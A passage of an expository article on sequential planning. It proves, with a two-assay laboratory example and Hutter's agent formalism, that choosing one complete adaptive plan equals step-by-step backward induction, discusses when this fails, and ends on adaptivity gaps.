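# Choosing a whole plan at once: when one selection over complete plans equals step-by-step planning

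## Plans, policies and programs: the basic setting

Sequential planning is the problem of choosing several actions in a row when the result of each one arrives before the next one starts. For example, a doctor orders a blood test, reads the result and then decides whether to order a scan. Statisticians study this problem as sequential experimental design, and researchers in control theory and artificial intelligence study it as planning under uncertainty. In all these fields, a planner can either decide one step at a time, waiting for each result, or choose once, before the first step, from a set of complete plans that specify what to do after every possible result.

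Suppose a laboratory has booked a week at a remote facility whose staff will carry out any protocol it sends, but it cannot amend the protocol after sending it. The protocol can still have forty stages, with the staff looking up each assay's result in a table to find which assay to run next. This one choice of protocol settles forty steps, and each step can depend on the results before it. Does choosing only once limit how far ahead the laboratory can plan? The same question arises for an AI system that predicts the results of experiments and selects one design, as in the Scientist AI proposal, since a "design" may be a procedure with many stages.

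### An example with two assays

In a small example, a laboratory wants to learn an unknown quantity θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has two assays, A and B. One always reports θ correctly, and the other returns a fresh coin flip on every run, regardless of θ. Each assay is equally likely to be the reliable one, independently of θ. A third procedure, the calibration run C, reveals which assay is reliable but gives no information about θ. The laboratory can make two runs in total, and its score is the number of bits it has learned about θ by the end.

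The laboratory scores only for what it learns about θ. If it finds out that B is the reliable assay and then stops, it scores zero, because it has learned only about its equipment.

### Stages, histories and plans

A *stage* is one experiment or action followed by one observed result. For example, running A and reading a 1 is a stage. The stages of a plan can differ. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a laboratory that wants to learn the properties of a fluid. In the first stage, the laboratory chooses the shape of an obstacle to place in the flow and observes the velocity in the wake. In the second, it chooses where on the obstacle to put a pressure sensor.

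The *history* is the record of all experiments and results so far. It is empty at the start, and after one stage of the example it might read "ran C, B is reliable". *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) writes it as $h_t = (\xi_1, y_1), \dots, (\xi_t, y_t)$, where $\xi$ is the design of an experiment and $y$ its result.

The *horizon* is the number of stages whose consequences count in scoring a candidate. In the two-assay example, the horizon is two if we score the candidate after the second run and one if we score it after the first. The right choice can depend on the horizon even when the history is the same. Huan and colleagues point out that, from the same state of knowledge, a good next experiment can depend on how many experiments remain. Run C, for example, is valuable only for what a later run can do with it.

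A *fixed list* is a sequence of steps that does not depend on the results, such as "run A, then run B". Statisticians call this a batch or static design, and it is also called an open-loop design. *Optimal Experimental Design Using A Consistent Bayesian Approach* (2017) gives the usual practical reason for using one, which is that a laboratory often cannot wait for one result before starting the next experiment.

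An *adaptive plan*, usually called a policy in technical writing, is a rule, settled in advance, that gives the next step for every possible history. For example, "Run A; after a 0 run B, after a 1 run C" is an adaptive plan. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998, *Artificial Intelligence*) draw such a plan as a tree. The top node holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to a node holding the next action. They call the tree a "complete recipe for t steps of conditional behavior". Whoever carries out the recipe only has to read each result and follow the matching branch, without any further planning or updating of probabilities.

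Every fixed list is also an adaptive plan that takes the same actions on every branch. Foster and colleagues likewise describe a static design as a policy with no adaptivity. The best adaptive plan therefore scores at least as high as the best fixed list, though this doesn't establish how large the difference is.

A *program* is a finite text of instructions that computes the next step from the history. "Run C, then run whichever assay C shows to be reliable" is a one-line program for an adaptive plan with two branches. The plan is the rule, and the program is one way of writing it down, so two different programs can compute the same plan. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, uses a similar formalism for artificial agents in general. In that formalism, a policy is a function from all past actions and perceptions to the next action, and the environment is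 a function from the actions to the next perception. Once an agent adopts a policy and keeps to it, the two functions together determine everything that follows. When results depend partly on chance, as with the unreliable assay, they determine the probability of every possible history instead. One choice can therefore settle many steps without anyone knowing in advance what those steps will be.

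### Predictor, selector and score

The *predictor* gives probabilities of results for any proposed experiment or plan. For two runs of A, for instance, it should give a probability of 3/4 that the readings agree, because they always agree if A is the reliable assay and agree half the time if it is not. For a longer plan, the predictor multiplies the probability of the first result by the probability of the second given the first, and so on along each branch, to get a probability for each complete history.

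The *selector* scores candidate plans with the predictor and picks one. A person with a spreadsheet of protocols and predicted results could fill this role. The *plan space* is the set of candidates that get scored, so the selector cannot pick a plan outside it, however good that plan is.

*Argmax* is the operation that returns the candidate with the highest score. If three protocols score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the maximum is the number 0.7 and the argmax is the second protocol. Huan and colleagues state the whole problem of sequential design as a single operation of this kind,

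$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} U(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over complete policies and $U(\pi)$ is the average total score of carrying one out. The sign ∈ allows for ties, and the two-assay example has plenty of them. Nothing distinguishes A from B at the start, so most plans have a mirror image, with the two names swapped, that scores exactly the same.

The score $U$ can be anything the planner cares about, including money or the cost of each run. For experiments the common choice is *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty about a stated unknown. Entropy measures the uncertainty: $H(\theta) = -\sum p \log_2 p$, where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. A 0-or-1 unknown with equal probabilities has an entropy of 1 bit. A test that reported it correctly nine times in ten would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its expected information gain would be about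 0.53 bits. For a plan $\pi$ with $T$ stages the definition is

$$I(\pi) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{h_T \mid \pi}\big[ H(\theta \mid h_T) \big],$$

the uncertainty at the start minus the average uncertainty after the last result. The average runs over all histories that the plan could produce, weighted by the predictor's probabilities, because the selector has to compute the score before any result exists.

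The planner can also calculate the gain stage by stage, as the expected gain each experiment adds to the history before it. Foster and colleagues prove that, for any plan, these gains add up to the plan's total expected gain. The best plan may not take the largest available gain at every stage, because the first experiment affects how much the planner can learn from the second.

### Two meanings of "single-step"

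People call a selector "single-step" either because it makes only one choice or because its horizon is one stage, meaning it looks only one stage ahead when it scores candidates. The laboratory with the remote facility is single-step in the first sense, since it chooses once and cannot change the plan afterward. A second laboratory might choose a new experiment every morning for years, scoring each candidate only by what that day's result would teach. It would make hundreds of choices but be single-step in the second sense.

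Foster and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two properties with a planner that must place two cuts on a line from 0 to 1 so that the three pieces are as even as possible. If the planner scores each cut by its immediate effect, it puts the first at 1/2 and the second at 1/4 or 3/4. The best pair is 1/3 and 2/3. Although this planner chose twice, its short horizon made it do worse than a planner that chose once from all possible pairs of cuts would have done.

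The technical literature uses similar words for both properties. When *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) contrasts cumulative information gain with a "single-step criterion", the phrase refers to the horizon. *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (Jiang, Karrer and colleagues, 2020) uses both senses. Its subject is Bayesian optimization, the search for the highest point of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, by choosing where to evaluate it next. The paper describes most existing rules as "one-step optimal", meaning optimal if the horizon were one. Its own "one-shot" method builds a tree of simulated results several stages deep, gives every node its own next query, and optimizes all the queries jointly in one calculation. "One-shot" refers to that single calculation, while the horizon in their experiments runs to four stages.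 The method then takes only the first query from the optimized tree, so a user who repeats it after each real result is replanning.

The two properties combine freely:

| | Score counts only the next result | Score counts the results of all remaining stages |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, before the first stage | Pick one experiment, run it and stop | Pick one complete plan and carry it out |
| A new choice after every result | Greedy selection | Replanning with the full horizon |

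Choosing a complete plan once gives the same expected score as replanning with the full horizon, under conditions made precise in a short proof.

Two other terms can cause the same confusion. Huan and colleagues warn that "one-step lookahead" is not greedy selection. In one-step lookahead, the selector maximizes over the next experiment only, but it adds to each candidate's immediate score an estimate of everything the later stages will bring, so the horizon stays at full length. Huan and colleagues also distinguish greedy selection from step-by-step algorithms for assembling a fixed list. These algorithms add one experiment at a time, but no results arrive between additions, so the result is still a fixed list.

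The phrase "the next result" is also ambiguous. Foster and colleagues note that a fixed list of experiments amounts to one large experiment, with a larger set of possible designs and a larger set of possible results. An adaptive plan can be treated the same way, with the whole tree as the design and the complete history as the result. If the remote facility runs forty stages and reports back only on Friday, then from the laboratory's side it has run one experiment and received one result. We therefore learn little about a selector's horizon from the statement that it "scores only the next experiment" unless we also know what may count as an experiment in its plan space. Measuring the horizon in stages removes the ambiguity.

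### How many plans there are

In the two-assay example, a fixed list names one of three experiments for each of the two runs, which gives 3² = 9 lists: AA, AB, AC, BA, BB, BC, CA, CB and CC. An adaptive plan names a first experiment, then a second experiment for each of the first's two possible results. Each of these three entries can be A, B or C, so there are 3³ = 27 adaptive plans. Nine of them are the fixed lists, which have the same second experiment for both results. In the other 18, the second experiment depends on the first result.

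The general count follows the same reasoning. Suppose that every stage offers $k$ experiments, that each experiment has $m$ possible results, and that there are $T$ stages. A fixed list makes $T$ selections, so there are

$$k^T$$

fixed lists. An adaptive plan has one node at the first stage, $m$ at the second, $m^2$ at the third and $m^{T-1}$ at the last. (The final result calls for no further experiment, although it does count in the score.) The nodes add up to $(m^T - 1)/(m - 1)$, and each can hold any of the $k$ experiments, so there are

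$$k^{(m^T - 1)/(m - 1)}$$

adaptive plans. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, derive this formula and call the growth doubly exponential in the horizon, because $T$ sits in an exponent of an exponent. For a small check, Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, draw all the two-stage plans for two actions and two observations, and there are 2³ = 8 of them. If experiments had only one possible result each, the number of nodes would be simply $T$ and the two counts would coincide, as they should when there is nothing to adapt to.

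Some texts give larger numbers for the same problem. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) defines a policy on histories that include both the planner's own past actions and the observations. The two-assay example has seven such histories at which a choice could arise, the empty one and one for each combination of the three first experiments and two results. That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 rules. Most of the extra entries are never used. A rule that starts with C must still specify a choice for after starting with A, but changing that entry has no effect in the laboratory. Each of the 27 plans appears 81 times among the 2,187 rules.

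Both counts leave out plans that pick experiments at random. Leaving them out does not lower the best achievable expected score. If a fair coin toss decides between two plans, the expected score is halfway between theirs, so it cannot exceed that of the better plan. Aras and colleagues also restrict their search to deterministic plans.

Kaelbling and colleagues build a tree with $T$ stages from a first action and, for each of the $m$ results, a complete tree with $T - 1$ stages. The number of trees is therefore $N_T = k \cdot N_{T-1}^{\,m}$. In the example, $N_1 = 3$ and $N_2 = 3 \cdot 3^2 = 27$. With two possible results, each added stage squares the number of plans and multiplies the square by $k$. A laboratory with ten experiments to choose from, two possible results for each and ten stages has $10^{10}$ fixed lists and $10^{1023}$ adaptive plans. An eleventh stage raises these numbers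 to $10^{11}$ and $10^{2047}$.

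## Why one choice among complete plans equals a series of choices

The two-assay example has only 27 adaptive plans, so we can score them all. The best plan gets 1 bit, and so does a laboratory that chooses its second run only after seeing the first result. The two approaches score equally for any number of stages, provided that the laboratory choosing step by step considers the consequences for all the remaining stages. An adaptive plan has a separate entry for each history, so picking the best plan amounts to picking the best entry for every history.

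### Scoring the two-assay example both ways

If the laboratory runs C and then the assay that C shows to be reliable, it always learns θ, so this plan scores 1 bit. None of the other 26 plans scores more than 0.5 bits.

In the plan "run A, then run B", one of the two assays reports θ correctly, so if the readings agree, they both equal θ. This happens half the time. If they disagree, the laboratory can't tell which is correct, and θ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The plan therefore gives an average of 0.5 bits of information about θ. "Run A, then run C" gives the same average, because half the time C shows that the reading from A was correct, and otherwise it shows that the reading was a coin flip.

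Running A twice is worse. The readings agree with probability 3/4. When they do, the shared reading is correct with probability 5/6, which leaves about 0.65 bits of uncertainty. They disagree with probability 1/4, in which case A must be the unreliable assay and the laboratory still knows nothing about θ. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.74 bits, so the score is 0.26.

Of the 27 plans, one scores 1 bit, twelve score 0.5, eight score 0.38, two score 0.26 and four score 0. The plans that score 0.38 start with assay A or B, then repeat it after one of the two results and use a more informative assay after the other.

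The laboratory can also work backwards from the second run. For each possible first run and result, it finds the second run with the highest expected final score. If C has shown that A is reliable, running A gives 1 bit and any other run gives nothing. If the first run was A and it read 1, running B or C brings the expected total to 0.5 bits, while running A again brings it to only 0.26. For each first run, the laboratory then averages the best scores over the possible results, and it chooses the first run with the highest average.

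| First run | Complete plans, each scored as a whole | Working backwards: best second run after each result | Working backwards: value of the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | then the reliable assay: 1; then A in either case: 0.5; then the unreliable assay: 0; then C again: 0 | "A is reliable": run A, 1; "B is reliable": run B, 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| A | then B: 0.5; then C: 0.5; after a 0 run B, after a 1 run A: 0.38; then A: 0.26 | reads 0: run B or C, 0.5; reads 1: run B or C, 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5 |
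| B | the same as for A, with the names swapped | reads 0: run A or C, 0.5; reads 1: run A or C, 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5 |

In each row, the best complete plan has the same score as the backward calculation gives for that first run. The backward calculation doesn't list complete plans, but its choices together form a complete plan of running C first, then running A if A is reliable and B if B is reliable.

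### The result and its proof

Suppose that there are $T$ stages, with finitely many experiments and results at each. Let $S(h_T)$ be the score of a complete history $h_T$, such as the number of bits learned about θ, so that a plan's score $U(\pi)$ is the average of $S$ over the histories it could produce. To work backwards, set $V_T(h_T) = S(h_T)$ for every complete history, and then for each earlier stage compute

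$$V_t(h_t) = \max_{\xi} \sum_{y} p(y \mid h_t, \xi)\; V_{t+1}(h_t, \xi, y).$$

Here $p(y \mid h_t, \xi)$ is the predictor's probability that experiment $\xi$ gives result $y$ after the history $h_t$, and $V_t(h_t)$ is the best expected final score from that history onward. The theorem is that

$$\max_{\pi} U(\pi) = V_0(h_0),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all adaptive plans and $h_0$ is the empty history.

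For two stages, a plan consists of a first experiment $\xi_1$ and a rule $\xi_2(\cdot)$ that gives the second experiment for each first result $y_1$. Write $Q(\xi_1, y_1, \xi_2)$ for the expected final score when $\xi_1$ has returned $y_1$ and the laboratory runs $\xi_2$ next. The best plan scores

$$\max_{\xi_1}\; \max_{\xi_2(\cdot)}\; \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid \xi_1)\; Q(\xi_1, y_1, \xi_2(y_1)).$$

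The sum has one term for each result $y_1$, and each term contains only one entry of the rule, $\xi_2(y_1)$. Changing the entry for a 0 has no effect on the term for a 1. Since probabilities are never negative, the sum is largest when each entry makes its own term as large as possible:

$$\max_{\xi_2(\cdot)} \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid \xi_1)\, Q(\xi_1, y_1, \xi_2(y_1)) \;=\; \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid \xi_1)\, \max_{\xi_2} Q(\xi_1, y_1, \xi_2).$$

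On the left, the laboratory picks a whole rule before the first result, while on the right it picks one experiment after seeing that result. Similarly, a school can find the group of one pupil per class with the greatest combined height by taking the tallest pupil in each class, without comparing every possible group. Maximizing both sides over $\xi_1$ completes the proof for two stages.

For $T$ stages, the proof repeats this exchange. With one stage, a plan is a single experiment and the two calculations are identical. Now suppose that the theorem holds for $T-1$ stages from any starting history. A plan with $T$ stages is a first experiment together with a separate plan of $T-1$ stages for each first result, as in the trees of Kaelbling and colleagues. Its score is

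$$U(\pi) = \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid \xi_1)\; U(\pi_{y_1} \mid \xi_1, y_1),$$

where $\pi_{y_1}$ is the plan that follows result $y_1$. These shorter plans have no entries in common, so the planner can maximize each one separately. By assumption, the best plan after $y_1$ is worth $V_1(\xi_1, y_1)$. The best plan that starts with $\xi_1$ is therefore worth the average of these values, and the best choice of $\xi_1$ gives $V_0(h_0)$.

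The proof also shows that replanning along the way can't improve on the best plan. Suppose a plan reaches some history with probability 0.1, and the experiment it specifies there is 0.3 bits worse than the best one. Switching to the best one would raise the plan's total score by 0.03 bits, so the plan wasn't the best. The best plan therefore contains a best choice at every history it can reach with positive probability. If the laboratory runs the selector again after each result, still counting all the remaining stages, it can't find a better continuation than the one it already has. It may take a different step where two are tied, as B and C are after a first run of A, but its expected score stays the same.

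Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, give both forms for experiments in general. They use Bellman's principle of optimality, a standard result in control theory, to turn the single argmax over policies into a backward recursion. Their score is the sum of a reward or cost for each experiment and a final reward for what the laboratory has learned. The theorem also covers this score, because every term is a function of the complete history. Their designs and results can vary continuously, so guaranteeing that the recursion yields an optimal policy requires mild technical assumptions.

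### Strategies for games and rules for sampling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) reduces a game of many moves to a single choice by each player. A player can write down in advance a set of instructions, which the book calls a strategy, that covers every contingency, including chance events and all the opponent's possible moves. A deputy or a machine could then play the game without consulting the player again. Each player therefore only has to choose one strategy from a list of all their possible strategies. The outcomes form a table, with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns.

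A similar idea in statistics came out of weapons testing. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, an ordnance captain complained that a test with a fixed number of rounds could be wasteful, because an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was plainly better or worse and the test could stop. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

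Wald (1945), *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, gives a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. The investigator sets the acceptable risks of the two possible wrong decisions beforehand, and the results then determine when to stop. The investigator chooses the whole rule at the start, without knowing how many rounds the test will take.

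Statisticians soon began to treat such a rule as a single object with a single score. Miyasawa, in a paper presented in 1950, defines a sequential decision function whose decision after $j$ observations depends only on those $j$ observations, and assigns the whole function one average loss. Wald's paper *Statistical Decision Functions* applied theorems about two-person games to the choice of such functions, and his 1950 book of the same title added the design of the experiments to the theory. QuantEcon instead solves the original sampling problem step by step, using dynamic programming, the general name for working backwards.

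### Hutter's two forms of one agent

Marcus Hutter's work on an idealized artificial agent sets the two forms side by side. His agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it produces an action and receives a perception, part of which is a reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, first treats the case in which the agent knows the probabilities of the environments it may face. He defines the best agent with one argmax:

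$$p^{\mu} := \arg\max_{p} \sum_{q} \mu(q)\; V_{1m}^{pq}.$$

Hutter writes $y$ for the action and $x$ for what comes back, so here $y$ is an experiment and $x$ is its result. The two-assay example fits his formula if the remote facility's staff send the final score, in bits, with the last reading.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-assay example |
|---|---|---|
| $y_k$ | the action in cycle $k$ | which run to make at stage $k$ |
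| $x_k$ | the perception in cycle $k$ | the reading, with the score added at the end |
| $r(x_k)$ | the reward contained in $x_k$ | 0 at stage 1, the bits learned at stage 2 |
| $m$ | the last cycle that counts | 2 |
| $p$ | a policy, which gives the next action for any past perceptions | one of the 27 plans |
| $q$ | a possible environment, which gives the next perception for any actions | "θ is 1, B is reliable, and A will read 0 and then 1" |
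| $\mu(q)$ | the probability that $q$ is the true environment | how likely that combination is |
| $V_{1m}^{pq}$ | the total reward from cycle 1 to cycle $m$ when $p$ runs in $q$ | the score of that plan in that case |

For each policy, this formula weights the total reward the policy would collect in each environment by that environment's probability and adds up the results. The agent then chooses the policy with the largest sum. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) presents the choice in the same way, as a search through an enumerated list of policies. AIXI is the version of Hutter's agent that doesn't know the true probabilities and instead uses a mixture over all computable environments.

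In the recursive form the agent chooses one action at a time. With the conditional probability in its usual notation, the formula is

$$V^{*}_{km}(yx_{<k}) = \max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k} \big[\, r(x_k) + V^{*}_{k+1,m}(yx_{1:k}) \,\big]\; \mu(x_k \mid yx_{<k}\, y_k).$$

The string $yx_{<k}$ is the history before cycle $k$, and $yx_{1:k}$ adds the action and perception of cycle $k$ to it. The value $V^{*}_{km}$ is the highest expected reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$, and zero once cycle $m$ is over. The agent considers each action $y_k$, averages over the perceptions $x_k$ that might follow, adds the best it can expect afterward, and takes the action with the highest total. This is the backward calculation from the proof, except that it counts rewards as they arrive.

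When we write out the recursion for two cycles, the agent's first action is

$$\arg\max_{y_1} \sum_{x_1} \max_{y_2} \sum_{x_2} \big( r(x_1) + r(x_2) \big)\; \mu(x_1 x_2 \mid y_1 y_2).$$

The maximum over $y_2$ stands to the right of the sum over $x_1$ because the agent picks its second action after seeing the first perception. If both maxima stood to the left of both sums, the formula would give the best fixed list of actions.

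The argmax form assigns a probability to each whole environment, while the recursive form assigns one to each perception. Hutter connects them by adding the probabilities of all environments that would return the given perceptions after the given actions. For instance, two runs of A can both read 1 because A is reliable and θ is 1, which has probability 1/4, or because A is unreliable and both coin flips came up 1, which has probability 1/8. The probability of two readings of 1 is therefore 3/8.

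According to Hutter's Theorem 5, the two forms produce the same actions. In the theorem, the agent chooses a complete policy again in every cycle, from those that agree with the history so far, and carries out only that policy's next action. Hutter adds that if the last cycle $m$ stays constant, these repeated choices coincide with the single choice in his definition. Apart from ties, the agent then behaves the same whether it chooses a complete policy once, chooses one again in every cycle, or chooses one action at a time.

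The 2003 text states the theorem without proof. Hutter gives the proof in his earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He writes it out for an agent in its second cycle that looks ahead to the third, and says the general case is completely analogous but messier to write. The key step is $\max_{y_3(\cdot)} \sum_{x_2} = \sum_{x_2} \max_{y_3}$, the same exchange of a maximum and a sum as in the two-stage proof above. Hutter describes this part of his theory as the essence of sequential decision theory, and remarks that von Neumann and Morgenstern's book already contains the alternation of averages and maxima as a special case.

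Some texts define an optimal policy more strictly than the single argmax does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a policy is optimal only if it attains the best value at every history, including histories that its own actions would never produce. The argmax doesn't constrain what the policy does at those histories, because those choices don't affect the score.

### When the equality fails

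The proof relies on several conditions, and a small change to the example can break any one of them. Some of these failures favor the laboratory that chooses step by step, and others favor the one that chooses once.

The selector must choose from all the adaptive plans, or at least from a set that contains one of the best. If we remove the winning plan from the 27, the best remaining plan scores 0.5, while a laboratory that chooses step by step can still score 1. Limiting the candidates to fixed lists excludes the winning plan and 17 others. The fixed lists include "run C, then A" and "run C, then B", but not the plan that runs C, then runs A after one result and B after the other. Exchanging the maximum and the sum depends on being able to combine branches in this way.

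The same goal must apply from beginning to end. Hutter allows the last cycle that counts to move, for example so that the agent always maximizes the next $h$ rewards. He notes that the agent's chosen policy can then change from one cycle to the next. Suppose a voucher is worth 1 point on Monday and gains a point every day, and its owner always counts only today and tomorrow. On Monday, the best plan is to redeem it on Tuesday for 2 points, but on Tuesday, the best plan is to redeem it on Wednesday for 3. An owner who chose once and kept to the plan would redeem it on Tuesday, but one who replans every day would never redeem it.

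The probabilities must also stay the same, and they may depend only on what has happened so far. Suppose the facility's staff read each protocol before they start, and resent branching protocols so much that they carry them out carelessly, making every reading a coin flip. Calibrating and then running the reliable assay would now score 0, and a fixed list such as AB would be the best plan at 0.5. Working backwards can't account for this, because at each history it considers only past experiments and results, while the staff respond to the whole plan. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, exclude such cases with an assumption they call act-state independence.

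A laboratory that chooses step by step also needs to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the proof, the probability of a second result given the first is the probability of both divided by the probability of the first. Suppose a laboratory runs C, sees that B is reliable, and forgets to revise its probabilities. A and B still seem equally good, so it picks A and learns nothing. If it always picks A, it gets 1 bit when A is reliable and 0 when B is, for an average of 0.5 bits. The winning protocol would still give it 1 bit, because the staff only have to look up the result of C in a table.

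The score must be an expected value. Suppose instead that a planner scores plans by their average payoff minus its variance, to discourage risk. A fair coin pays nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the planner may take either 1 point or 2. The plan "take 1" has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.25. The plan "take 2" has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 0. The planner will therefore choose "take 1" if choosing before the toss, but will take 2 points if choosing after seeing tails, because both amounts are then certain and 2 is more.

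Huntley and Troffaes work out which choice rules avoid this conflict. They consider any rule that takes a set of options and returns the acceptable ones, whether or not it uses probabilities. Choosing a whole plan with such a rule agrees with choosing afresh at every later point exactly when the rule has three properties. First, if two options give the same rewards in every case that is still possible, the rule returns both or neither. Second, the rule ranks all options in a single order, with ties allowed. Third, the choice does not depend on what would have happened on a branch that can no longer occur. Maximizing expected utility has all three properties as long as every branch has positive probability. Penalizing variance violates the third, because the 0 points for heads affect the choice after tails.

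A rule that leaves some options unranked can also cause a conflict. Huntley and Troffaes use a rule that rejects an option only if another is better in every possible case. Suppose there are two possible cases, and option X yields (1, 0), Y yields (0, 3) and Z yields (2, 1). The planner can take Z at once or move on to a choice between X and Y. Someone who compares complete plans rejects X, because Z yields more in both cases. Someone who has already moved on can compare only X and Y, neither of which is better in both cases, and may end up with X. The backward calculation can still find the right set of plans for this rule. It keeps both X and Y at the later choice, then drops X at the first choice, where Z is also available. Agreement between the two calculations is therefore a weaker requirement than agreement between a planner's choices before and after moving on.

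The expected value also has to exist. De Blanc considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and whose utility has no upper limit. He proves that if the agent can compute ever-higher guaranteed levels of utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, because in some environments utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. The agent therefore can't choose a policy by finding the highest expected utility. He suggests a bounded utility function as the simplest remedy. Expected information gain about an unknown with finitely many values is already bounded, since a laboratory can't learn more than the uncertainty it started with, which is 1 bit in the two-assay example.

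Whoever chooses the next step has to remember what matters about the history. Suppose one shift at the facility runs C and goes home without leaving a note. The next shift has to make the same choice whether C favored A or B, so it can't expect more than 0.5 bits. The backward calculation would still give 1 bit, because it uses a separate entry for each history, while here the two histories share an entry. A full record isn't always necessary, and for the winning plan a note with a single letter, A or B, is enough. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) defines policies on any memory that the agent updates after each action and observation, with the complete history as a special case. Huan and Marzouk use the current probabilities of the unknown quantity as the memory, along with any physical facts that affect later experiments.

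Someone must carry out the plan as written. If the staff misread their table one time in ten and run the wrong assay, the winning protocol gives 0.9 bits on average instead of 1. The planner may also depart from the plan. Huntley and Troffaes point out that if the planner can reconsider at each step, only the planner's own resolve keeps the plan in force. They suggest that one could therefore accept a choice of whole plans only where the planner cannot change their mind, for example because they have already told others what to do. This matters little when the other conditions hold, because the best plan then remains the best at every step. In the coin example, though, a planner who settled on 1 point has a reason to take 2 as soon as the coin lands tails.

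Finally, the plan has to cover every result that arrives. Suppose the calibration machine jams one time in ten and prints nothing, and the protocol has no instruction for a blank sheet. When it jams, the staff stop, so the plan gives 0.9 bits on average. A laboratory that chooses after each result would use its remaining run on A or B. A single run of either assay is correct with probability 3/4, which gives about 0.19 bits, so this laboratory would average about 0.92. The protocol would match that average if it included the line "if the sheet is blank, run A". But the selector will score this line as an improvement only if its predictor gives a jam some probability. Otherwise, all instructions for a blank sheet score the same, and Bayes' rule gives no answer after a jam because it would mean dividing by zero.

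## What is lost when the plan is a fixed list of steps

A laboratory that has to send the remote facility a fixed list can still plan as far ahead as it likes, because it can score the list by what it will know after the last reading, but it can't respond to anything it learns along the way. Huan and colleagues describe this as coordination among the experiments without feedback. In the two-assay example, the lack of feedback lowers the best score from 1 bit to 0.5. In other cases the loss can be much larger, or zero.

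### When a fixed list is good enough

Because a fixed list has the same next step on every branch, the maximum over the second experiment in the two-stage proof moves back to the left of the sum, and the value can only fall:

$$\max_{\xi_2} \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid \xi_1)\, Q(\xi_1, y_1, \xi_2) \;\le\; \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid \xi_1)\, \max_{\xi_2} Q(\xi_1, y_1, \xi_2).$$

The left side requires the same second experiment after every first result, while the right side allows a different one for each result. The two sides are equal exactly when a single experiment is among the best choices after every first result that can occur.

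If the first result is certain in advance, the sum has only one term and the two sides are equal. Directions through a building, for example, can be a fixed list because the corridors don't move. This case is of little use when the score is in bits, because the laboratory learns nothing from a reading it can already predict with certainty.

A fixed list can also be good enough when the results are uncertain. Suppose the laboratory weighs a sample on several scales. Its initial uncertainty about the weight follows a bell curve, and so do the errors of each scale, whose spread the laboratory knows. Each weighing narrows the laboratory's curve by an amount that depends on the scale's accuracy, while the reading only moves the curve's center. The laboratory can therefore choose the scales before it starts and lose nothing. Huan and colleagues note a related property of linear models with Gaussian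 noise: the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine the unknowns, doesn't depend on their values.

### The threshold search

A cable has 1,024 segments. One segment has a fault, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. A technician can attach a meter at any of the 1,023 joints between segments and learn whether the fault is to the left or right.

With an adaptive plan, the technician first tests the middle joint, which leaves 512 segments, then tests the middle joint of those, and so on. Each test halves the number of candidates. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten tests always find the fault.

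Testing ten joints chosen in advance divides the cable into only 11 sections and shows which one contains the fault. Even if the joints are evenly spaced, each section has about 93 segments. A fixed list needs all 1,023 tests to be sure of finding the fault, because a fault in one segment and a fault in the next give different results only at the joint between them. Without a test at the joint between segments 500 and 501, for example, a fault in either segment would give the same results.

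The adaptive plan also contains all 1,023 tests, each at one node of its tree. But a technician who follows the tree makes only the ten tests along one path, while one who follows the fixed list has to make all 1,023.

The same search appears in machine learning when a learner must find the cutoff of a threshold classifier, which gives one label to numbers below the cutoff and another to numbers above it. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), a learner that receives randomly drawn labeled examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reach an error rate of ε, while a learner that picks each example after seeing the previous label needs only on the order of log(1/ε). According to *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(*m*) + 1 chosen labels can replace *m* randomly drawn ones, so 11 requests can replace 1,024 examples. Savings this large usually require simple classes of rules and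 favorable noise, according to *Interactive Machine Learning*.

The size of the loss depends on which tests are available. If the technician could number the segments in binary and ask, for each of the ten digits, whether the faulty segment's digit is a 1, ten fixed questions would find the fault and feedback would not help. Feedback would not help either if each test could check only one segment. Ten such tests would find the fault with probability 10/1,024, whichever ten segments they checked, because after each failure all the unchecked segments are still equally likely. Feedback does help with the joint tests, because each answer changes which joint is worth testing next.

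### Adaptivity gaps

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, introduced a measure of this loss, the *adaptivity gap*. For a single problem, it is the value of the best adaptive plan divided by the value of the best fixed list. For a class of problems, it is the worst case,

$$\sup_{I} \frac{\text{ADAPT}(I)}{\text{NONADAPT}(I)},$$

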